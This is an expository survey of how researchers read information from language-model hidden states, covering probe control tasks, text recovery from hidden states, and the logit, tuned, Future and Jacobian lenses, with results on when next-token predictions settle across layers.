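A probe's score depends on what the probe learns as well as on what the hidden state makes available. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy.

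High selectivity suggests that the hidden state encodes the property. Low selectivity is inconclusive because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the probe may or may not have relied on irrelevant features.

Control tasks have a weakness that matters particularly for token identity: each word's random tag is fixed, so a hidden state that encodes the word also makes the tag available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probing method that scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on parts of speech. That gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Selectivity can also mislead when comparing layers. If deeper layers encode the current token less clearly, the control task becomes harder, so selectivity may rise even if the hidden state encodes parts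 of speech no better.

A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe and removes only the other information about the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe might just have learned to detect position. To test this, the control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed it. A similar control for the previous token would shuffle the labels among positions with the same current token. A probe that outperformed that control would be using information beyond what the current token suggests about the previous one.

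### Recovery in practice

Recent inversion studies show that recovery depends on what the decoder receives. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed 10-token web texts from GPT-2 Small's last-layer hidden states at all positions. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until the model produced nearly the right hidden state, then tested the real tokens nearest to that embedding. This recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000.

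Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. In a comparison on 100 of these prompts, SipIt was at least 27 times faster and recovered every text, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

Recovery from a single hidden state is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to write out a text of 512 tokens from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right with a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, and 4.7% with an untrained one. When the encoder had instead learned to reproduce its input, a new decoder got 33.5% right, and for texts of 256 tokens such a system reached 95.4%. A vector of this size can therefore hold far more recoverable text than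 it does after next-token training.

Badger also reports an entropy ratio, which was 0.31 for the next-token model and 0.26 for the untrained one. The ratio compares the decoder with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which a decoder could beat just by learning which tokens are common, so it doesn't measure what share of the text the hidden state holds. A measure of usable information would subtract the gain from learning token frequencies. The difference between the two models is more informative. Next-token training made the text slightly easier to recover, by 0.43 nats per token, or about 220 nats over the whole text. The low accuracy doesn't show that the information was missing, because the decoder had a limited training budget and the theorem applies to untrained networks too.

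Recovering a prompt from one hidden state is easy, however, when the prompt is on a short list. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to hidden states from the middle of Mistral-7B and looked for the closest match among 500 candidate texts. With ordinary kinds of noise, the match was right 93% to 95% of the time, even when the noise shifted the model's predictions by about 7 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence. In GPT-2, an inverter that used the whole sequence of hidden states reproduced 94% of the texts exactly. It reproduced none after Bell added noise that was strongest in the coordinates that matter least for prediction.

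To see where the differences between prompts lie, Bell measured how strongly small changes in each direction of the hidden state affect the loss. If differences between prompts pointed in random directions, the 128 most sensitive of d directions would account for about √(128/d) of the distance between two prompts. Ten models came close to this value. For Mistral-7B, where d = 4,096, the formula gives 18% of the distance, or 3% of the squared distance. Most of the difference between two prompts therefore lies in directions where small changes affect the prediction less. During training, next-token prediction benefits little from keeping this content easy to read or from removing it.

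It is less certain how insensitive these directions are. In Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models, the 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the measured sensitivity. But Bell estimated sensitivity from only 200 gradients, which can span at most 200 directions, so a high share for the top 128 was almost inevitable. Two halves of the sample also gave different directions. In TinyLlama and Phi-2, with 2,000 gradients, the share was about 58%.

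Mistral-7B's predictions evidently depend on the less sensitive directions taken together, even though a small change along any one of them matters little. Deleting the 128 most sensitive directions from the model's hidden state shifted the predictions by only 0.06 nats, while keeping only those 128 shifted them by several nats. In GPT-2 models, deleting the sensitive directions did more damage than keeping only those directions.

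### Why total entropy can rise while tokens fade

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* uses a small trained network to estimate hidden-state entropy, and the estimates rise with depth in Llama 3.2-1B. The network converts each hidden state into a string of zeros and ones from which it can approximately rebuild the state. The method adds up the entropies of the individual bits. This gives the true total only if the bits are independent, so training penalises correlations between them. The estimates were accurate on artificial data with a known number of random bits.

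With exact arithmetic, the entropy of the last hidden state would equal the entropy of the text at every layer. The estimated entropy rises across layers because more of the text becomes detectable at the method's limited resolution. The estimate can also fall for longer texts, as it did at the last position when prompts for a sentiment task contained more worked examples. A one-to-one map can't lose information, so the hidden states must have become more similar at the resolution of the binary code.

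The rise is compatible with a fading current token because the two measurements count different things. Let B be the binary code of a hidden state. The text fully determines B, and its entropy splits into two parts:

H(B) = I(B; current token) + H(B | current token).

The first part can't exceed the entropy of a single token, which is around 10 bits. The second part is everything else B reveals about the text, which can reach hundreds of bits. Suppose the code at a low layer has 9 bits about the current token and 20 bits about the rest, while the code at a high layer has 4 and 150. Total entropy has risen from 29 to 154 bits, while information about the current token has fallen by more than half. The additional content may cause part of that fall, since a decoder with limited resolution has to pick out the same token from a much more varied set of hidden states.

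## How the next-token prediction forms across layers

As the current token becomes harder to read from the hidden state, the next one becomes easier. This result comes from cluster counts and linear probes, which rely on a decoder from outside the model. A lens stays closer to the model's own prediction because it reads an intermediate hidden state with the model's unembedding. Depending on the lens and the model, the prediction seems to appear after one layer, build up throughout the stack, or emerge only near the top.

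### The logit lens

For the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, the logit lens computes

LogitLens(h(t, ℓ)) = softmax(U · Norm(h(t, ℓ))),

where Norm is the model's final normalisation and U is the unembedding. In a model with L layers, the actual prediction is

softmax(U · Norm(h(t, ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L))),

where u(k) is what layer k adds at that position. The lens drops all these later terms, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

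The method comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), about the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The post's main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top choice changed from "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer to the correct "oregressive" in the final output. After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". Other early choices, such as "Garland", made no sense. By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top.

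The input seemed to disappear much faster. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so before the first layer the lens returns roughly the current token. To compare each layer's distribution q with the final distribution p, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). After a single layer, the hidden state already looked more like the final output than the input, and it then converged smoothly. At first, nostalgebraist expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual switch in between. The post instead proposes that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction almost at once and then refines it.

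One example suggests that the model retains information about its input even when the lens doesn't show it. In a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept a record of the first "plasma" to copy it.

Two commenters suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead of the output, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The current token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Three commas in the same passage faded at very different rates, and the first "plasma" stayed unusually prominent. The author guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" faded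 even at their first appearance.

Part of the original jump may come from how the divergence is calculated. Suppose the model ends up certain of "into", while the input embedding gives "into" a probability of e⁻⁴⁰. The divergence from the final output is then 40 nats. If the first layer flattened the distribution, giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability, the divergence would fall to ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats, although no prediction had formed. Against an input distribution that is certain of "tea", the same flattening would raise the divergence from 0 to 10.8 nats. The post found the same pattern of a large jump towards the output and a smaller one away from the input.

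However, the hidden state has to move a long way from the input embedding. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, linked all pairs of tokens whose input embeddings were more similar than a set threshold. In text generated by six open models, between 0.07% and 9.1% of pairs of consecutive tokens were linked. In five of the models, consecutive tokens were linked less often than when Hu shuffled the same tokens. A model therefore can't usually reach its prediction by moving the current token's embedding to a close neighbour.

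### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens detects only what lies along tokens' output vectors, so it misses the current token if a layer has rotated it into another direction. The copy suppression study found that GPT-2 Small's first layer rewrites the current token in another form, and the larger GPT-2 may well do the same. The input could therefore disappear from the 2020 plots mostly because the model has re-encoded it rather than discarded it. In models with untied embeddings, the lens can miss the current token even before any layer has run, because a token's input and output vectors can be nearly perpendicular.

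The lens can also miss a prediction when intermediate states don't use the same coordinates as the output. nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect that they will. Residual connections make it easy for layers to leave the coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither forces a model to keep the same coordinates, however. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the original lens gave no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B below layer 21.

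In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranked the current token first in more than half of the layers. A researcher who had started with these models would have concluded that transformers retain their input through most of their layers. Researchers also found neurons in the OPT family that suppress the current token, but in OPT 125M, the smallest OPT model, such neurons evidently don't displace it from first place in the early layers.

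Even where the lens gives plausible tokens, it systematically favours some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared these averages with those of the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two diverged by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the averages of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their test differed by 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise from one layer to the next because the lens's bias shrinks rather than because the model has computed new evidence for that token.

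### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the change of coordinates by training a separate linear map for each layer:

TunedLens(h(t, ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) h(t, ℓ) + b(ℓ)).

The vector b(ℓ) stands in for the average of what the later layers would add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A(ℓ) maps the directions that layer ℓ uses to the ones that the unembedding uses. For Llama-2-7b, A(ℓ) has 16.8 million weights, about an eighth as many as each linear probe that Feucht and colleagues trained on that model.

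Training starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, and minimises the average divergence D(p‖q), where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The lens learns to match the model's prediction, even when it is wrong, rather than the next token in the text. Training therefore rewards it less than an ordinary probe for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Training took only 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

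Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens per model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the Pythia family, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell fairly smoothly towards the final layer. The tuned lens also had much less bias than the logit lens. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, so the coordinates seem to change gradually across layers.

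A trained lens could rely on features that the model doesn't use. To check this, the researchers searched for directions in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most. They then removed the same directions at layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output generally had larger effects on the model's output too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

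Another test, on Pythia 160M, replaced a hidden state's values along its ten most important directions with values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's final prediction tended to shift in similar ways. This agreement grew with depth and was somewhat better than for the logit lens. These tests support the claim that the tuned lens reads features the model uses. They don't establish that the model has formed the lens's prediction at the layer being read, because later layers may use the same features in a different way.

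The logit lens detects a prediction once the model represents it in output coordinates, while the tuned lens measures how much of the prediction a linear map can extract. Unlike the Jacobian lens, neither is designed to find tokens beyond the next one.

### Early guesses and common words

The early guesses that a trained lens decodes are often common tokens that later layers replace. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common first-layer guesses changed by the final layer, as did almost all first-layer guesses outside the thousand most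 common tokens.

Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine," in which early layers predict common tokens and later layers replace them with ones that fit the context. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead. They think this is because the logit lens cannot decode early states. They also ran two checks to see whether the tuned lens was creating the preference for common tokens.

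In the first check, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same average probability at early layers as the model does at the end, so the lens doesn't inflate their probability. But the result also suggests a less interesting explanation for the guesses, because common tokens will dominate the top guesses of any well-calibrated decoder that has little information about the next token. For example, a lens that ignores the text and always gives "the" a probability of 5% and every other token less would have about the right average for "the", yet "the" would be its top guess at every position. The constant b(ℓ) alone can produce such guesses, even if the hidden state contains no proposal for "the".

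For the second check, they trained a new lens in which "the" counted only a thousandth as much as usual. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, so the training loss's emphasis on common tokens probably doesn't explain the result. But the test reduced the weight of only one token, and the lens still learned from other common words that may lie in similar directions.

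However, the guesses can't all be defaults, because Lombardo and colleagues could already read the final choice after layer 1 at 20% of positions. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of Wikipedia text, so always guessing it would match far fewer positions, even allowing for models' tendency to choose common tokens more often than texts contain them. The early hidden state must therefore contain some evidence about the next token. Much of it could come from the current token alone, since "New" often precedes "York".

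How well early layers predict the next token also depends on whether training rewards them for it. Ordinary training applies its loss only at the final layer, so it doesn't directly reward a readable prediction at earlier layers. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version fine-tuned to predict the next token from its shallow layers too. With a trained readout at each layer, the fine-tuned version was more accurate at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points. The original was as good or better at the final layer.

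### From possible answers to one answer

Tasks with a fixed set of answers let researchers distinguish a model's expectation of a valid answer from its final choice. Gupta and colleagues gave models four solved examples followed by a new question, either from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D, or from a test of whether a text is positive or negative. The tuned lens ranked the valid answers near the top by about the middle of the stack, but which of them ranked first kept changing in the later layers. On the sentiment test, Pythia-6.9B on average favoured "positive" until the last layer.

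They then tested this without a lens, using activation patching. They copied the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment prompt into the same layer of an exam prompt. When they did this at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, so the remaining layers could identify the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt. When they did it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

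In three of the four models, this change happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid answers at the top. This was not the case in Llama3-8B, because the lens also gave a high rank to "neutral", which was not one of the options. The patching results are better evidence here because they show when the hidden state starts to determine the output.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) also reports that the answer becomes fixed in the middle layers, in this case for multiple-choice and classification tasks. It treats the layer where this happens as a static property of the model. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so the layer may be different for ordinary text.

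### Which tokens settle early

A prediction's settling depth is the first layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. It can be much deeper than the layer where the right token first ranks top, because another token may overtake it in between. Hu cites work by Lioubashevski and colleagues in which the leading tokens settled in order of rank. Later layers may therefore still be changing the order of the lower-ranked tokens after the top one has settled.

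Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top guess around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. They also found that the top guess at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

But the default guess distorts this comparison. If a lens initially predicts "the" everywhere, it will be right from the first layer wherever the model's final prediction is "the". Counting the last time a token reaches the top instead of the first gave a similar pattern, but the problem remains because a correct default may stay at the top through every layer. Function words probably settle earlier partly because they are easier to predict and partly because the lens had guessed them without evidence.

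When a model answers a factual question, the layer at which it settles on a word can depend on what precedes that word. For example, a model may complete "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City", one token at a time. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, predicting "City" takes little further computation. One-token answers appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of longer answers took until about layer 25 in both.

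Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can start. The comparison doesn't establish this, since longer names may also be rarer. It also covered only correct answers. When the models answered incorrectly, longer answers didn't take more layers than one-token answers, although later tokens still generally appeared in earlier layers than the first.

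Settling depth is related to how hard an example is to learn. For multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues compared settling depth in Pythia 12B with the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. Examples learned later tended to settle at deeper layers in all 11 tasks they list, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative in two tasks, so the direction of the relationship can depend on the choice of lens.

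Recent measurements on whole texts tend to find that predictions settle late. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) studies a model that applies a shared set of layers 24 times. When predictions were read through the model's own output layer, about half were stable by step 16 and 80.9% by step 23, while the remaining 19.1% settled only at the last step. Settling was uneven across steps, with 13.5% of predictions settling at step 14 alone. Predictions also settled late in most of the six models Hu examined. Both studies used the logit lens or an equivalent, which can't distinguish a prediction formed late from one formed earlier but only later converted into the output layer's coordinates.

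### Deleting and swapping layers

Intervening on whole layers avoids having to choose a readout. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared the output with the intact model's. Depending on the model and layer, 72% to 95% of the top predictions stayed the same without retraining. The first layer was an exception, as deleting or swapping it left predictions close to random in every model. In some models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage.

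Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, even though a swap changes the input to both. Either the middle layers compute much of their output independently of one another, or later layers compensate for the damage.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose that inference has four stages:

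| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to recent tokens; damage from removing the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Falling entropy under the logit lens; neurons that promote tokens |
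| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens; large feed-forward outputs |

In the second stage, linear probes were most accurate at detecting whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. At those layers, the logit lens's predictions still had high entropy, which started to fall only around the middle of the model. The features therefore seem to be available before the model uses them to predict the next token. But the logit lens would also give uncertain predictions if the model had already formed a prediction in coordinates the lens doesn't read, so the evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages is weaker than the evidence that removing the first layer does damage. The researchers describe the boundaries as approximate and say that several stages may overlap within one layer.

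### Neurons that promote or suppress candidates

The last two stages depend largely on neurons in the feed-forward layers. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding, as in the OPT study, and looked for neurons that strongly affect the scores of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest (high kurtosis). Prediction neurons mainly raise the scores of those few tokens (positive skew), and suppression neurons mainly lower them (negative skew).

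Prediction neurons started to appear around the middle of the stack and were most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them in the last layers. These were defined only by their effect on the output, unlike the neurons lower in OPT that write against the current token. The divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction fell fastest roughly where prediction neurons became more common. This is partly expected because both measurements use the unembedding, so neither would detect the contribution of a neuron that promotes tokens in other coordinates.

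To test whether such neurons work as a group, the researchers trained probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to decide from the preceding text whether the next token ends in "-ing". Some individual suppression neurons did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. So the information is spread over many neurons, though the model may combine them differently than the probes do.

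In a more direct test, the researchers ran each layer in a block of five twice before moving on to the next. Doing this in the second half of the stack made the final predictions more certain than the unmodified model's. Benchmark results also improved when the block was at 80% to 90% of the depth. These results fit the idea that the upper layers sharpen a prediction, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of suppression neurons, because the repeated layers also contain prediction neurons and attention heads.

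### Whether harder predictions use more layers

Csordás and colleagues also found a change around the middle of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On maths problems, the logit lens's distribution started approaching the final one at about half the depth, and its top five tokens began to match the final top five. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it added to the residual stream, but it changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The upper layers therefore seem to contribute separately to the current prediction rather than build long chains of computation on one another.

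They also calculated a depth score, which rises when later layers have more influence on the processing of later tokens. The score did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. This seems to contradict the differences in settling depth. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder tasks, though both studies drew questions from the same dataset.

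But the measurements are compatible. Settling depth measures when the right token becomes readable, while the depth score measures which layers affect the rest of the computation. A model can run the same computation on every question and still make an easy token readable sooner, because that token needs less evidence to rank first. An early settling depth therefore doesn't prove that the model has finished computing at that position.

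A model with more layers might use them for new kinds of computation or do the same computation in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

Lombardo and colleagues found less uniform stretching in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. They identified the directions that each layer's trained lens changes most and measured how much these directions overlap from one layer to the next. The overlap rose, levelled off and then fell. They used this pattern to divide the layers into three phases, which covered on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. During the first phase, the share of positions where the lens already ranked the model's final prediction first rose from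 20% to 35%. In the second, the model narrowed down the candidate tokens, and in the third, it wrote the chosen token in output coordinates.

The method partly determines the number of phases, because it looks for one boundary in each half of the stack. The lens's largest corrections also don't necessarily show where the prediction is, since a prediction already in output coordinates needs no correction. But how the boundaries move with model size is informative. In Qwen2.5, about 90% of the layers added in deeper models fell into the middle phase, while the last phase stayed about the same length. In OLMo2, only about 60% did, and the other two phases grew as well. Deeper Qwen2.5 models therefore have a larger share of layers in which a prediction can exist without the logit lens detecting it.

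## Tokens beyond the next one

The logit and tuned lenses compare a hidden state only with the next token. But a middle-layer state may also contain information about later tokens. In "She poured the tea into a cup", the hidden state at "tea" might help predict "cup", three positions ahead.

A decoder that predicts "cup" from the state over "tea" may succeed only because people usually drink tea from cups. In that case it needs only the current token, and the model need not have computed anything about the end of the sentence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, although the model plans nothing. It is a stronger claim that the model has computed "cup" and encoded it in the state over "tea", and stronger still that it uses this encoding to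 produce "cup" or to choose words that lead up to it.

How many future tokens can be decoded from a hidden state also depends on the decoder. The top hidden state almost surely determines the whole prompt, so an unlimited decoder could recover the prompt, run the model on it, and produce the full continuation, provided the model always picks its top-ranked token. Any claim about how many future tokens can be decoded therefore needs to specify the decoder.

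### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested several decoders on GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The next token after "in" is "New", and the decoders test whether the hidden state at "in" also reveals "York" and "City".

One method uses a trained matrix to map the state at "in" linearly to either scores for "York" or the final state that the model will have at "New", which the unembedding can decode as "York". Another, a form of activation patching, copies the state into the same layer at the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and lets the model continue. The third replaces the words of that prompt with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer so that the continuation matches the original one. GPT-J's weights stay frozen.

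Each method's score was how often its top choice matched GPT-J's own output at 1,000 test positions. For the token at t+2, using states from layer 14, the learned prompt matched about half the time, the linear methods about a quarter and the fixed prompts about a fifth. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, reached 20.1%. The linear methods did only slightly better than that, so most of the evidence that the states contain information about later tokens comes from the learned prompt.

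Its accuracy fell slowly with distance. For multi-token names, it was 44% at t+2, 42% at t+3 and 37% at t+4. Pal and colleagues report similar or slightly higher figures for text in general. Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, but for later tokens it unexpectedly peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the model.

The patching method probably explains part of this peak. Later positions can attend to the copied state only in the layers above it, so patching at the last layer must fail for t+2 and beyond, whatever the state contains. The decline in the upper layers therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

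The slow decline with distance has a similar problem. When the researchers tested for "City", they put the true intervening tokens, "New York", after the copied state, which made "City" an easy guess. The bigram baseline accounts for some of this, but a closer control would keep the learned prompt and the intervening tokens and replace only the copied state with an uninformative one.

The test text was also easier than average because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Within this sample, accuracy at t+2 rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The lens works best on predictable text, where it's hardest to tell a stored plan from a good guess.

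Still, some readouts depend on facts that no bigram table contains. At the last word of "Marty McFly from", early layers gave places such as Australia, while layer 25 gave "Back to the Future", the film the character appears in.

### How quickly the signal fades

Other measurements suggest the distance depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had a Llama and a Qwen model generate comma-separated random samples.

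*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* reports that, from the early layers on, the hidden states at the commas accounted for some of the variation in later samples. At the samples themselves, the early to middle layers mainly reflected the current token, and information about later tokens appeared only in higher layers. This information dropped sharply with each further step ahead.

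As the series grew longer, the share of variance explained rose to nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen. The paper takes this as a sign that the model increasingly follows a plan. But a series that becomes more regular also becomes easier to predict from what is already there, so the rise alone can't distinguish planning from growing regularity.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures the mutual information between a model's computation on the prompt and its final hidden states at each token it then generates. When the model generated text from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules decide what can follow, the mutual information faded after the first few tokens. It stayed comparatively high when the model had to find a long path through a graph, which makes sense because an early step can make the destination unreachable. These results are only correlations.

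*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that most probing studies also fix the prediction distance in advance. A probe for t+4 can show whether information about that token is readable, but not whether the model itself uses a four-token horizon.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a Jacobian lens, which starts from how a small change in a hidden state affects the output. The lens doesn't require choosing how many tokens ahead to look or training on the model's predictions.

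Suppose we nudge the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ and let the remaining layers run. The final hidden state shifts at position t, which affects the next token, and at later positions t′, which affects later tokens. For a small nudge the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it:

∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ).

Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the intermediate state.

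This matrix differs from text to text. To find effects that hold in general, the researchers average it over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), with t′ ≥ t.

The result is one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding:

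JacobianLens(h(t, ℓ)) = softmax(U · Norm(J(ℓ) h(t, ℓ))).

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

The lens averages effects across texts, so it misses those that cancel out. Suppose a nudge of 0.01 along one direction raises the final "rabbit" component by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 in three texts. The slopes are 2, 3 and 1, so the average is 2. Along another direction, the slopes are 5, −5 and 0. These effects are larger in size in two of the texts, but they average to zero.

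A high score therefore means that the state would, in an average text, make the model more likely to write that word now or later, not that the model will write it in this text. For example, in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores high in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model still uses it to produce the answer, which changed from 8 to 6 when the researchers replaced the state's "spider" component with "ant". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps made the matching new answer the top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

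### Three ranges of depth

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they often show concepts other than the input or the next token. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next token.

One test shows both of the later ranges at a single position. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". At the token "ook", the middle layers gave "orange", and the final layers gave "edly", the rest of the word.

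Several statistics change at about the same depths. Near 38% depth, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the same top token starts to recur at neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. Near the final layers, this repetition disappears. The lens's agreement with the model's next token rises slowly through the middle layers, then jumps near the final ones.

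All these statistics depend on the lens, so the early noise could mean that the lens fails in the early layers rather than that the state contains no such concepts. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they found a change in the model near 38% depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% on, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This doesn't show whether earlier layers hold information about later tokens in another form.

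In the middle layers, the readout can contain steps towards an answer rather than a next-token prediction that strengthens steadily from layer to layer. On the arithmetic problem "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5's top readout was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled to 100 layers), and 49 only in the final layers.

A tuned lens tends to miss these steps because it is trained to match the final output. On the question about the spider, it can do well by predicting early that a number comes next. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant vector, which is the same for every input. This supports the suspicion that many early guesses of common words are defaults.

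But the next-token prediction can build up steadily across layers while the middle layers also represent concepts. No small set of the lens's directions accounted for more than 10% of the hidden state's variance. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions across the middle layers, while keeping those for the model's likely next tokens, most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. Much of the next-token prediction evidently forms outside the part of the state that this lens describes.

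### What the lens favours

Nearby positions can dominate an average over all later positions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or responded to, many others.

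They then rebuilt the lens using only selected pairs. The next-token score in the table counts how many consecutive top layers rank the true next token first. The concept score counts the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. Both scores are averages over six tasks.

| Position pairs in the average | Next-token score | Concept score |
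|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

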